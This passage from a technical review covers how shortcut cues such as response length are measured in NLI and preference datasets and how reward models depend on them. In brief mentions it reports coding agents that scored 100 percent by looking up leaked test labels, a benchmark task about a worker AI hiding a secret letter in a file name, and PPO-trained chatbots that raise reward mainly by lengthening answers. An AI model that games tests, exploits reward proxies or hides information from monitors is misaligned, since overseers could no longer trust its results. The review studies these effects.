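Clark and colleagues responded by training both models together, penalising the errors of the combined prediction and, with a weight of 0.2, those of the small model alone. This encourages the small model to take over the simple patterns. A further constraint pushed the two models to rely on different information once the label is known. If both use the word "not", the product of their predictions counts the same clue twice and becomes overconfident, so removing the clue from one model lowers the training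 loss.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Joint training (%) | Correction by a model built for the known bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, normal | 84.3 | 83.3 | 76.9 |
| MultiNLI, hard | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Questions about images, changed answer frequencies | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

The last column shows the results for a model restricted to a known shortcut, such as a hypothesis-only model for MultiNLI. It did better on the tests aimed at that shortcut but worse on HANS, which targets word overlap. For the image questions, the joint method also kept the small model at test time to rule out answers to which it gave almost no probability. This preserved legitimate rules such as the one about "How many" and accounted for 2.3 of the 10.7 points gained.

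A weak model can also miss a shortcut because another is easier to learn. Nam and colleagues' correction method trains one network to reinforce its early guesses, then trains a second to concentrate on the examples the first finds difficult. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, report its results on digit images with two coloured halves. The left colour matched the digit in 99 percent of training images and the right colour in 95 percent. The first network learned only the left colour. The second relied on the right colour instead, scoring 98.6 percent when only that colour matched the digit and 4.7 percent when only the left one did.

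Park and colleagues built their own weak model by forcing its internal features to be redundant, which limits how many distinct things it can represent. This weak model picked up both colours. The corrected network's accuracy was 79.1 percent when only the right-hand colour matched and 97.0 percent when only the left-hand one did, but only 18.3 percent when neither matched.

### Preference data and reward models

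Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to use scrambled text or small models to test the signals that now train language models. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes a shuffling test, but the test swaps questions between solutions and leaves the words in order. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) surveys ways to stop preference training from rewarding irrelevant features, including penalties for length, separate scores for length and quality, and extra training pairs in which neither response should win. None of the methods it lists starts from scrambled text or a small model's errors.

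Researchers have applied product-of-experts correction to reward models, but in a narrower form. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes work from 2023 that used it to separate response length from what people actually wanted. The paper adds that such methods generally handle one bias, which researchers must identify beforehand. A weak model that learns shortcuts without being told what they are would remove that requirement, so the lack of such studies is surprising.

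The difficulties would probably carry over as well. Length is partly a legitimate cue, since some requests need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Bu and colleagues that two ways of removing the influence of length from reward models lowered their overall agreement with people's preferences. Failures more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. The paper also argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, so suppressing one can shift training towards another, much as the corrected digit network switched from relying on the left colour to relying on the right.

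## How is a handicapped model's score turned into a measurement?

Classifiers that see only the hypothesis have scored from 64 to 72 percent on SNLI. The score depends on both how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels and how well the classifier uses that information. One can separate the two by defining the best accuracy any model could reach from the hypothesis alone.

### The best attainable accuracy

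Call the reduced input z and the label y. P(y|z) is the probability that an example with input z carries label y. No strategy beats giving the most probable label for each z, so the best attainable accuracy is

A* = E_z[max_y P(y|z)]

where E_z is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur. As an invented example, suppose a probe sees only the lengths of two responses. In 60 percent of pairs one response is much longer, and annotators prefer it 70 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent the lengths are similar and don't help. The best attainable accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62 percent.

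A trained probe also gives one label for each z. This label is correct with probability at most max_y P(y|z), so the probe's expected accuracy on new examples is at most A*. Its accuracy is below A* if the probe had too little training data or cannot represent the best rule.

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks for which they could calculate A* exactly. In one task, a model has to judge whether a worker AI leaked a secret letter by writing it into a file name. The best attainable accuracy is 98.1 percent if the model knows the letter, 92.6 percent if it knows only that the letter is within a range of about four, and 85.5 percent if the range is about eight. Hiding more of the input can never raise the best attainable accuracy.

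A measured score can still exceed A*, by luck on a small test set or because test answers leaked. When Dai and colleagues gave coding agents access to the test labels, some scored 100 percent, often by looking up the answers. The same agents averaged less than A* when scored against the true probabilities.

On real data nobody knows P(y|z), so a probe's score on new examples serves as a lower bound on A*, apart from sampling error. Estimating A* directly is difficult. Dai and colleagues tried two standard methods that compare the labels of similar examples. Even with 4,000 examples, these methods often overestimated the lowest possible error rate, making the tasks look less predictable than they were.

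Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, instead estimate the best attainable performance from soft labels, which are probabilities such as the share of annotators who chose each answer. If the annotators saw the full input, this gives the ceiling for the full input. Estimating the ceiling for a probe would require soft labels from people who saw only z. When one label is much more common than the other, Ushio and colleagues consider the balanced error rate more appropriate than plain accuracy. The balanced error rate is the average of the two classes' error rates, so a model that always guesses the majority class gets 50 percent.

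### Usable information

Accuracy does not reflect how confident a model was. Log loss does, because it is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50 percent, 0.15 bits for 90 percent and 3.3 bits for 10 percent.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use log loss to define how much an input X helps a particular family of models V to predict a label Y. The family could be, for example, everything that BERT can compute with different weights. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve with a blank input, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can achieve with X. The usable information is the difference:

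I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The definition specifies a family because a text can contain information that a classifier cannot use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a classifier that cannot decrypt it gains almost nothing from it.

Hiding input and shrinking the model both remove functions from the family that a large network can compute from a premise and a hypothesis. Hiding the premise leaves only the functions whose output doesn't depend on it, and shrinking the network leaves only those that the smaller network can compute. The best remaining function cannot have a lower loss than the best in the original family, since the original family includes it. Even a very weak classifier can match the overall label frequencies, so H_V(Y) stays the same and usable information cannot increase.

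Training doesn't always find the best function, so a model given less input sometimes predicts better than one given all of it. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained a separate language model for each way of altering the earlier part of a Wikipedia text in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* Shuffling all the words of that earlier part removed 84 percent of the usable information it gave about distant later words. But keeping only its nouns slightly improved the predictions, even though a model with the full text could in principle have ignored the other words.

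Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced a version for single examples. They train one model g′ on the inputs and another, g, on blank inputs, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct label y of a new example x:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here ∅ is the blank input. If g gives the correct label a probability of 50 percent and g′ gives it 90 percent, the example scores 0.85 bits. If g′ gives it only 10 percent, the score is −2.3 bits, which means the input moved the model away from the correct label. Averaging the scores over all test examples gives the estimate of usable information. Very low scores can indicate wrong labels. One of the lowest scores in CoLA, the grammar dataset, was for "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset lists as ungrammatical.

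Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to SNLI with BERT, training a new model for each kind of input. The table shows their figures averaged over the three labels.

| Input | Usable information (bits) | Share of the full input's |
|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.19 | 100% |
| Both, words shuffled | 1.11 | 94% |
| Hypothesis only | 0.57 | 48% |
| Only the words that occur in both | 0.30 | 25% |
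| Premise only | 0.00 | 0% |

Comparing two models can also measure how much a new input adds to a known feature. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one model on the known feature alone and another on the feature together with the new input. The drop in loss from the first to the second is what the new input adds. Separate scores for the feature and the new input would not show this, because two sources with equal scores may contain the same information or entirely different information.

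Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured this on SHP, a set of paired Reddit comments in which upvotes determine the preferred one. The full text gave the language model T5 0.117 bits of information about the preference. The difference in length alone gave it 0.066 bits, and adding the text to that gave another 0.069. Length and text together therefore gave 0.135 bits, more than the text alone, even though the text already determines the lengths. Stating the length difference apparently made it easier for T5 to use. The gap is only 0.018 bits, though, and Zhang and colleagues disregard anything below 0.01 bits as possible estimation error.

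### The share recovered

A simpler summary compares the probe's gain over chance with the full-input model's gain:

share recovered = (probe − chance) / (full − chance)

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 preference pairs, chance accuracy is 50 percent, the probe scores 66 percent and the full-input model scores 72 percent. The probe beats chance by 16 points and the full-input model beats it by 22, so the probe achieves 16/22, or 73 percent, of the full-input model's gain over chance. For InferSent on SNLI, the same calculation with the figures given earlier gives 69 percent.

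The share depends on whether the scores are measured in accuracy or in bits. Suppose each model in the invented example has the same confidence on every pair, equal to its own accuracy. The probe then gains 0.075 bits per pair and the full-input model 0.145, so the share is only 52 percent. Close to chance, information grows roughly with the square of the gain in accuracy, so the weaker model's share is smaller in bits than in accuracy. This may partly explain why the hypothesis-only share on SNLI is 48 percent in bits but 69 percent in accuracy, although the two figures also come from different models.

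The share also doesn't measure how good the full-input model is. That model's score has a ceiling because annotators disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the people who labelled its training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72 percent agreement for comparisons of summaries.

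A model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree, although researchers often treat that rate as the ceiling. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular response with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², while a model that always picks the more popular response matches an annotator with probability a. If a is 83.6 percent on every pair, the annotators agree 72.6 percent of the time and the model scores 83.6 percent. If the annotators are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the model's score equals the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 72.6 percent therefore puts the ceiling between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. In the invented example, the probe's 16 points would be between 48 and 71 percent of the attainable gain.

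Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in simulations that a model can agree with noisy annotators more than they agree with each other. The model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while theirs against each other was 0.58. Collecting more labels per item can reduce the noise. In the summary data, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

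A ceiling can also change how good a score looks. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs. They describe their trained model, which scored 61.1 percent, as approaching the single-rater ceiling of 74.1 percent, but it had covered less than half the distance from 50 percent to that ceiling.

The ceiling should be estimated from different annotators than those who supplied the scoring labels, or it will fit the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes splitting each item's annotators into two groups for this purpose. If a classifier still clearly beats the ceiling, the procedure treats this as a warning of leaked labels, a badly estimated ceiling or mismatched test conditions, rather than as superhuman performance.

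### Which examples each model gets right

Two datasets can have the same share recovered but differ greatly in which examples the models get right. Both invented datasets below have the same totals as the example above.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 5,600 | 4,800 |
| Only the full-input model right | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Only the probe right | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Neither right | 1,800 | 1,000 |
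| Full-input model, total | 7,200 (72%) | 7,200 (72%) |
| Probe, total | 6,600 (66%) | 6,600 (66%) |
| Share recovered | 73% | 73% |
| Full-input accuracy where the probe is right | 85% | 73% |
| Full-input accuracy where the probe is wrong | 47% | 71% |

In dataset A, the full-input model does well on examples where the probe's cues work and slightly worse than guessing where they fail. In dataset B, it does almost equally well on both kinds of examples, so its success has little to do with those cues. The share recovered is 73 percent for both datasets because it depends only on the totals.

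Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), expresses the difference in one number. If the two models' errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.66 × 0.72 of the pairs and both wrong on 0.34 × 0.28, which adds up to 57 percent. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The models are both right or both wrong on 74 percent of the pairs in dataset A and on 58 percent in dataset B. This gives κ = 0.39 for A and 0.02 for B. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out, κ cannot reach 1 when the models' accuracies differ. Here its maximum is 0.86.

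Noisy labels can produce the same pattern as dataset A, which looks like evidence that the full-input model relies on the probe's cues. Suppose the full-input model always picks the response that most annotators would prefer, and scores 72 percent only because a random 28 percent of the labels go against the majority. A probe that scores 66 percent must then pick the majority's choice on 86 percent of the pairs. Most of the probe's errors would be on pairs whose label goes against the majority. The full-input model also gets those pairs "wrong", so it would score only 29 percent on the pairs the probe misses. Before blaming shortcuts, researchers should therefore have several new annotators label a sample of the pairs that both models missed. A high figure like dataset B's doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since the full-input model may be using others that only the full input reveals.

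### Splitting the data and measuring sampling error

The bound on a probe's accuracy holds only if the test labels are new to the probe. Preference datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt, so a random split puts related items in both the training and test sets. All the items from one prompt should go in the same set.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a test in which individual responses were split at random into training and test sets. For 74 percent of the test responses, the other response in the pair was in the training set. The activation classifier had learned features of each pair, so it tended to give a test response its partner's label, which is always the wrong one. Leakage can thus lower a score as well as raise it. The study also found an accidental handicap, a 384-token limit that cut off the ends of long conversations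 and made 615 of 8,000 pairs identical. With the correct split, fixing this raised another classifier's accuracy from 56.5 to 60.6 percent. The same mistake in a full-input model would make the share recovered too high.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends using a fixed code computed from each prompt, or other natural unit, to assign it to one side of the data split, so that items don't change sides when the dataset grows. It also treats implausibly good results as a sign of leakage. In one case, a classifier of homepages had an AUC of 0.86, but an earlier, cleaner estimate was 0.75. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

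Even with a clean split, a finite test set leaves sampling error. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The probe's 66 percent on 10,000 pairs has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 points either way. The share recovered is less certain because it divides one small difference by another. Its 95 percent interval is about 4 points either way in dataset A and 5 in dataset B. With 500 test pairs, the margins would be 18 and 23 points, making a share of 73 percent too imprecise to be useful.

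Since both models answer the same pairs, the interval for the gap between their scores should be calculated from the differences on individual pairs. For the six-point gap, that interval is ±1.0 points in dataset A and ±1.3 in dataset B. Treating the two scores as independent would give ±1.3 for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences, along with the correlation between the models' scores.

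Items that share a prompt also carry less information than independent ones. If the 10,000 pairs came from 2,000 prompts and a probe got either all five pairs for a prompt right or all five wrong, the effective sample size would be 2,000, and the interval around 66 percent would widen from ±0.9 to ±2.1 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this with a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test set, drawing whole groups of related items instead of single ones.

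### Probes of different strength

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. They don't show how much more a better probe would find. Researchers can get some idea of this by training several probes, from a word counter to a large pretrained network. Each gives a lower bound on the attainable accuracy, so the best probe is the most informative, provided that they choose it on separate validation data. Picking the highest of many test scores would favour probes that did well by luck.

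A larger probe isn't always better. Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error in an estimate of usable information grows with the complexity of the family of probes and shrinks with the amount of data. Overfitting worsens log loss sooner than accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data, usable information on the test set was lowest at the end, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. If a probe is scored in bits, its training should therefore stop when its log loss on validation data stops improving.

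Every reported score should come with the probe's size, its pretraining and the number of training examples. Size and pretraining matter because a large pretrained probe may succeed by using its knowledge of the world. The number of examples matters most when a probe fails. If retraining the probe on half the data lowers its score further, the score is still rising with more data, which suggests that the probe has not yet found everything the reduced input contains.

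## How much of human preference data can be predicted from surface features?

The simplest probe for a preference pair ignores the content and always picks the longer response. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to three datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies under instructions that made one better than the other, and those instructions determined the label.

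The table compares the rule with reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on the full text. It also shows the rule's gain over guessing as a share of the reward models' gain.

| Dataset | Always pick the longer (%) | Reward model (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7 | 61.5 | 50% |
| Stack | 59.6 | 70 | 48% |
| RLCD | 63.1 | 80 | 44% |

Counting tokens thus gives about half the gain that the reward models got from the full text. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores also correlated with length, with an average correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

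Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair to see how a weak pattern in the labels could have such a strong effect. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the models learned little from them. The models became confident mostly on pairs that fitted the length rule, and most of their confident errors were on pairs where the annotators had preferred the shorter answer.

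### Training a chatbot on length alone

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common way to train a chatbot with a reward model. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers while a penalty keeps it close to its starting version. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the scores but also lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

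To separate the effect of longer answers from improvement at a given length, the researchers sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Suppose that 100-token answers always score 0.2 and 200-token answers always score 0.8. If training raises the share of 200-token answers from 10% to 90%, the average score rises from 0.26 to 0.74 entirely because of length, with no improvement within either band.

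The real results for WebGPT were close to this extreme. The average score rose by 0.82, but only by 0.02 within length bands, or 2 percent of the total. The within-band share was 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack, where the starting answers were already near the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty that kept WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens, and the within-band share rose to 15 percent. They conclude that longer answers explain 70 to 90 percent of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

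This comparison shows how the reward model's score rose, but not whether the answers improved. In another experiment they replaced the reward model with a formula that sees only the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. Language models then judged the trained chatbot's answers against those of its starting version on 500 test prompts per dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained chatbot won.

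| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length formula | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Length formula without the penalty for drifting | 53 | 58 | 51 |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The formula did about as well as the reward model, although it didn't depend on the content of the questions or answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers generated without this training were longer than those of the chatbot trained on the formula, yet they won only about half of their comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the chatbot has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

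A good win rate is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length. The preference data may still contain other information, however. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Stack after discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. The chatbot trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the standard PPO chatbot's answers 57 percent of the time.

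### Training on the opening of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of both responses in each training pair, trained reward models on these openings, and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better. The table gives accuracy in percent. People wrote the responses in SHP, the set of Reddit comments, while language models wrote those in the other three datasets.

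| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the information separating good from bad responses is concentrated near the beginning. However, they describe cutting only the training responses and say the resulting models can assess full ones, so the RewardBench responses were apparently complete. The table therefore shows that models can learn to judge full responses by training on openings, but it doesn't show that they can judge a response from its opening alone.

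In another experiment, they shortened the responses being assessed. They took a chatbot already trained on preference pairs and compared how much that training had raised the probability of each response. The chatbot's choices agreed well with the labels when it was given only the openings, and agreement rose as it was given more of each response. This experiment ablated the input without retraining the chatbot, so a model trained on openings might do better.

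Cutting each response by the same proportion also preserves their relative lengths. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, keeping 40 percent of each leaves 160 and 80, so a rule that picks the longer one would score the same as before. Keeping the first 50 tokens of each would remove most of this length clue.

The overall scores also average over large changes in the benchmark's parts. With 40 percent of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 70.4 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 81.0. The results have no error bars, so the half-point gain in the total may be random variation in training. An opening is also not necessarily superficial, because the first sentence of a reply often contains the answer or a refusal, and a person could reasonably choose between two replies on that basis.

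### Regressions on many features

A regression can estimate at once how much length and other properties each contribute to predicting preferences, and PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, suits this well. Its participants wrote a prompt, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

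Length had the strongest association with the ratings. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusal language, such as disclaimers about being an AI, with ratings 2.1 points lower. Similarity between the answer and the prompt, which a model cannot compute from the answer alone, was associated with ratings 3.7 points higher.

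These associations explain only a small part of the variation in ratings. Which model wrote an answer and where the answer appeared on the screen together explained 19.5 percent of the variation in ratings among answers to the same prompt. Adding length, formatting, positive tone, praise for the user and refusal language raised this to 23.1 percent, and adding seven more measures, including similarity to the prompt, raised it to 25.6 percent. The 19.5 percent already includes some surface features indirectly, because some models usually write longer or more heavily formatted answers.

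Preferences were easier to predict when the two answers came from different models. A regression on nearly all these features, plus the model's identity and the screen position, put 65.8 percent of pairs in the right order. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in the conversations, the feature weights learned from the first answers predicted the preferred one only 54.8 percent of the time. Two answers from one model are also more alike, which makes any prediction harder.

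In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which features predict a reward model's success on a pair. They used PRISM and COMMUNITY, another dataset of human preferences, and trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each, with every pair in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they averaged the probability assigned to the correct preference, once over the 20 models trained on the pair and once over the other five.

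They then described each response with 84 features, mostly through automatic annotation by language models:

- Nine measure length, vocabulary and complexity, and are mostly surface features.
- Fifty-five describe emotion, politeness and what the response does in the conversation. Single words can often reveal these, but identifying them reliably takes some understanding.
- Twenty cover other behaviour, such as complying, refusing, accepting the user's framing without question, or presenting itself as human. These also depend on content.

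Verhoeven and colleagues added facts about how each dataset was made, such as which model wrote a response, who rated it and how strongly they preferred one response. They used a small neural network to predict the reward model's success from the differences between the preferred and rejected responses. The network's R-squared, the share of variation it explained, was 0.56 for seen pairs and 0.52 for unseen pairs on PRISM, and 0.63 for seen pairs and 0.38 for unseen pairs on COMMUNITY.

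These figures measure how well the network predicted a reward model's performance on a pair, so they do not mean that surface features predict half of human preferences. The network's inputs were also already arranged by which response people had preferred, and many were not surface features. The results do show patterns in where reward models succeed and fail. The models tended to do well on unseen pairs when people had preferred the longer or more complex response, and had to memorise many of the exceptions. On PRISM, the pairs they got right only after training on them often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word.

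The strongest predictor on PRISM was which model wrote each response. The reward models never received the writer's name, but could recognise its style. They favoured responses from models that people generally preferred, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which such a model had written the rejected response. COMMUNITY lacks this clue because one model wrote all the responses to each prompt.

On COMMUNITY, the raters' background mattered more. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's English or topics that could explain the result. They conclude that the reward models had memorised a trait of the group through its prompts and preferences. This is an artifact of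 how the dataset was assembled, and deleting words or counting tokens would not have revealed it.

### Data in which surface features predict little

Length predicts preference much less well in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* reports that always picking the longer reply matched the human choice in 51.8 percent of 8,000 held-out pairs. Picking the reply with the larger norm, the overall size of the numbers in a language model's internal state, matched it in 52.9 percent, though the norm is not a surface feature of the text. A classifier that combined length and norm also scored 52.9 percent.

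Linear activation classifiers scored about 61 percent on the same pairs, and a small nonlinear one scored 64.9. The length rule therefore recovered at most 16 percent of their gain over guessing, compared with about half of the reward models' gain on WebGPT. Preferences in HH-RLHF are hard to predict by either method, but length explains little of the classifiers' gain. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly reports that preferred responses were slightly longer on average, but that length alone did not separate them from rejected ones.

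Surface features also have modest effects in a large collection of more recent votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In a regression that included each model's identity, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in length raised the odds of winning by 8.3 percent, which moves the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent for two otherwise evenly matched answers. The same calculation gives 52.6 percent for bold text and 53.9 percent for a more varied vocabulary.

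Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. The increase in odds for bold text was 15.8 percent when people voted after one message and 3.1 percent when they voted after several. People chose whether to continue, so the difference does not prove that longer conversations made them less sensitive to formatting.

### When is length a good reason to prefer an answer?

A surface feature that predicts preferences may reflect something people reasonably want. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and headings can make it easier to use. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in the PRISM data. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This also held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so these participants'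 preferences about length were at least partly conscious.

The French votes also fit this explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the length difference raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent among shorter answers, but by only 6.3 percent among longer ones. We would expect this if people want enough information and care less about length once they have it.

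If style is only a distraction, removing its influence should make a ranking of models more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing their rankings with benchmarks that do not use human votes. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the original ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The drop after adjusting for formatting alone is well within sampling error. But these benchmarks measure capability, and people may reasonably vote for a clear answer over one from a more capable model.

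Some studies also use "surface" for properties that take judgement to assess. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found that a group of "surface" features explained clinicians' choices between medical answers slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. These features were length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness. A more complete answer may mention a warning sign that the other omits, so this result does not show that clinicians chose on superficial grounds.

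Experiments that change length directly may also change quality. In 99.3 percent of the original pairs in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was also longer, which made length and quality almost impossible to separate. The researchers reversed the length difference by generating new text and showed the new pairs to the same annotators, but the new text may have added useful analysis as well as words.

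*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes the narrower standard that length should not change a reward when correctness stays the same. Its test uses school mathematics problems, for which a language model can write the same correct solution briefly or at length. By this standard, an older reward model was biased towards long solutions, while some newer ones penalised them. The test works because mathematics has a clear criterion of correctness. For advice or an explanation, added detail may itself make one answer better.

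Another approach is to check whether the responses people prefer actually help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to solve mathematics and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants chose which of two plans they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random. The researchers measured each plan's helpfulness by its users' accuracy and speed, adjusting for differences in skill.

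They then tried to predict both preference and helpfulness from five simple features: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and a readability score. The table gives adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of features and can fall below zero when the features explain almost nothing.

| Outcome | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Which plans people preferred | 0.123 | 0.137 |
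| Which plans helped people | −0.017 | 0.052 |
| Which plans reward models and a judge preferred | 0.371 | 0.578 |

The simple features predicted people's preferences better than they predicted helpfulness, and predicted the models' preferences better still. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52.0 percent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 percent of the trivia questions. Participants did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. In one trivia pair, people preferred a plan to look for a director's "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his "major films". The preferred wording led several of them to an irrelevant page, and accuracy was 67 percent with that plan and 100 percent with the other.

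Some of the gap may come from noise, because only about seven people used each plan, which makes its helpfulness hard to measure. People preferred plans with fewer steps for both kinds of question, and in trivia this preference was justified, because shorter plans did help them more. In mathematics the number of steps made no detectable difference to how well they did.

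## Do trained reward models use the question they are grading?

Reward models take both the question and the answer as input, but their training may do little to teach them to use the question. A preference dataset rarely contains the same two answers under several different questions, so a model can learn to score the preferred answer higher from the answers alone, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. Such a model would fit its training data but score incorrectly when a familiar answer appears under a question it doesn't suit.

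### Hiding the question from mathematics graders

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* examines four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a math problem is correct. The researchers had a language model write 32 solutions to each problem. They recorded a reward model's score r for each solution, altered the input in one of six ways, and recorded the new score r\*. The absolute error |r − r\*| measures how much the alteration changed the score.

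| Alteration | What the reward model received | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | The solution alone | Small |
| Question swapped | The solution with another problem's question | Moderate |
| Numbers changed | The solution with random numbers in its question | Largest of the three changes to the question |
| First steps cut | The question and the second half of the solution | Usually smaller than for the last steps |
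| Last steps cut | The question and the first half of the solution | Often larger than for the first steps |
| Only the final answer kept | The question and the final answer | Largest of the cuts |

All the scores can change without changing which solution ranks highest, so the researchers also compared rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Removing the question changed the ranking less than the other alterations they compared, and much less than cutting the first half of the solution.

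The practical test was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives the percentage of picks that are correct, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The strong generator is a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and the weak one is a general model with 1 billion parameters.

| Input to the reward model | Strong generator, best of 16 (%) | Weak generator, best of 8 (%) | Weak generator, second reward model (%) |
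|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First steps cut | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last steps cut | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

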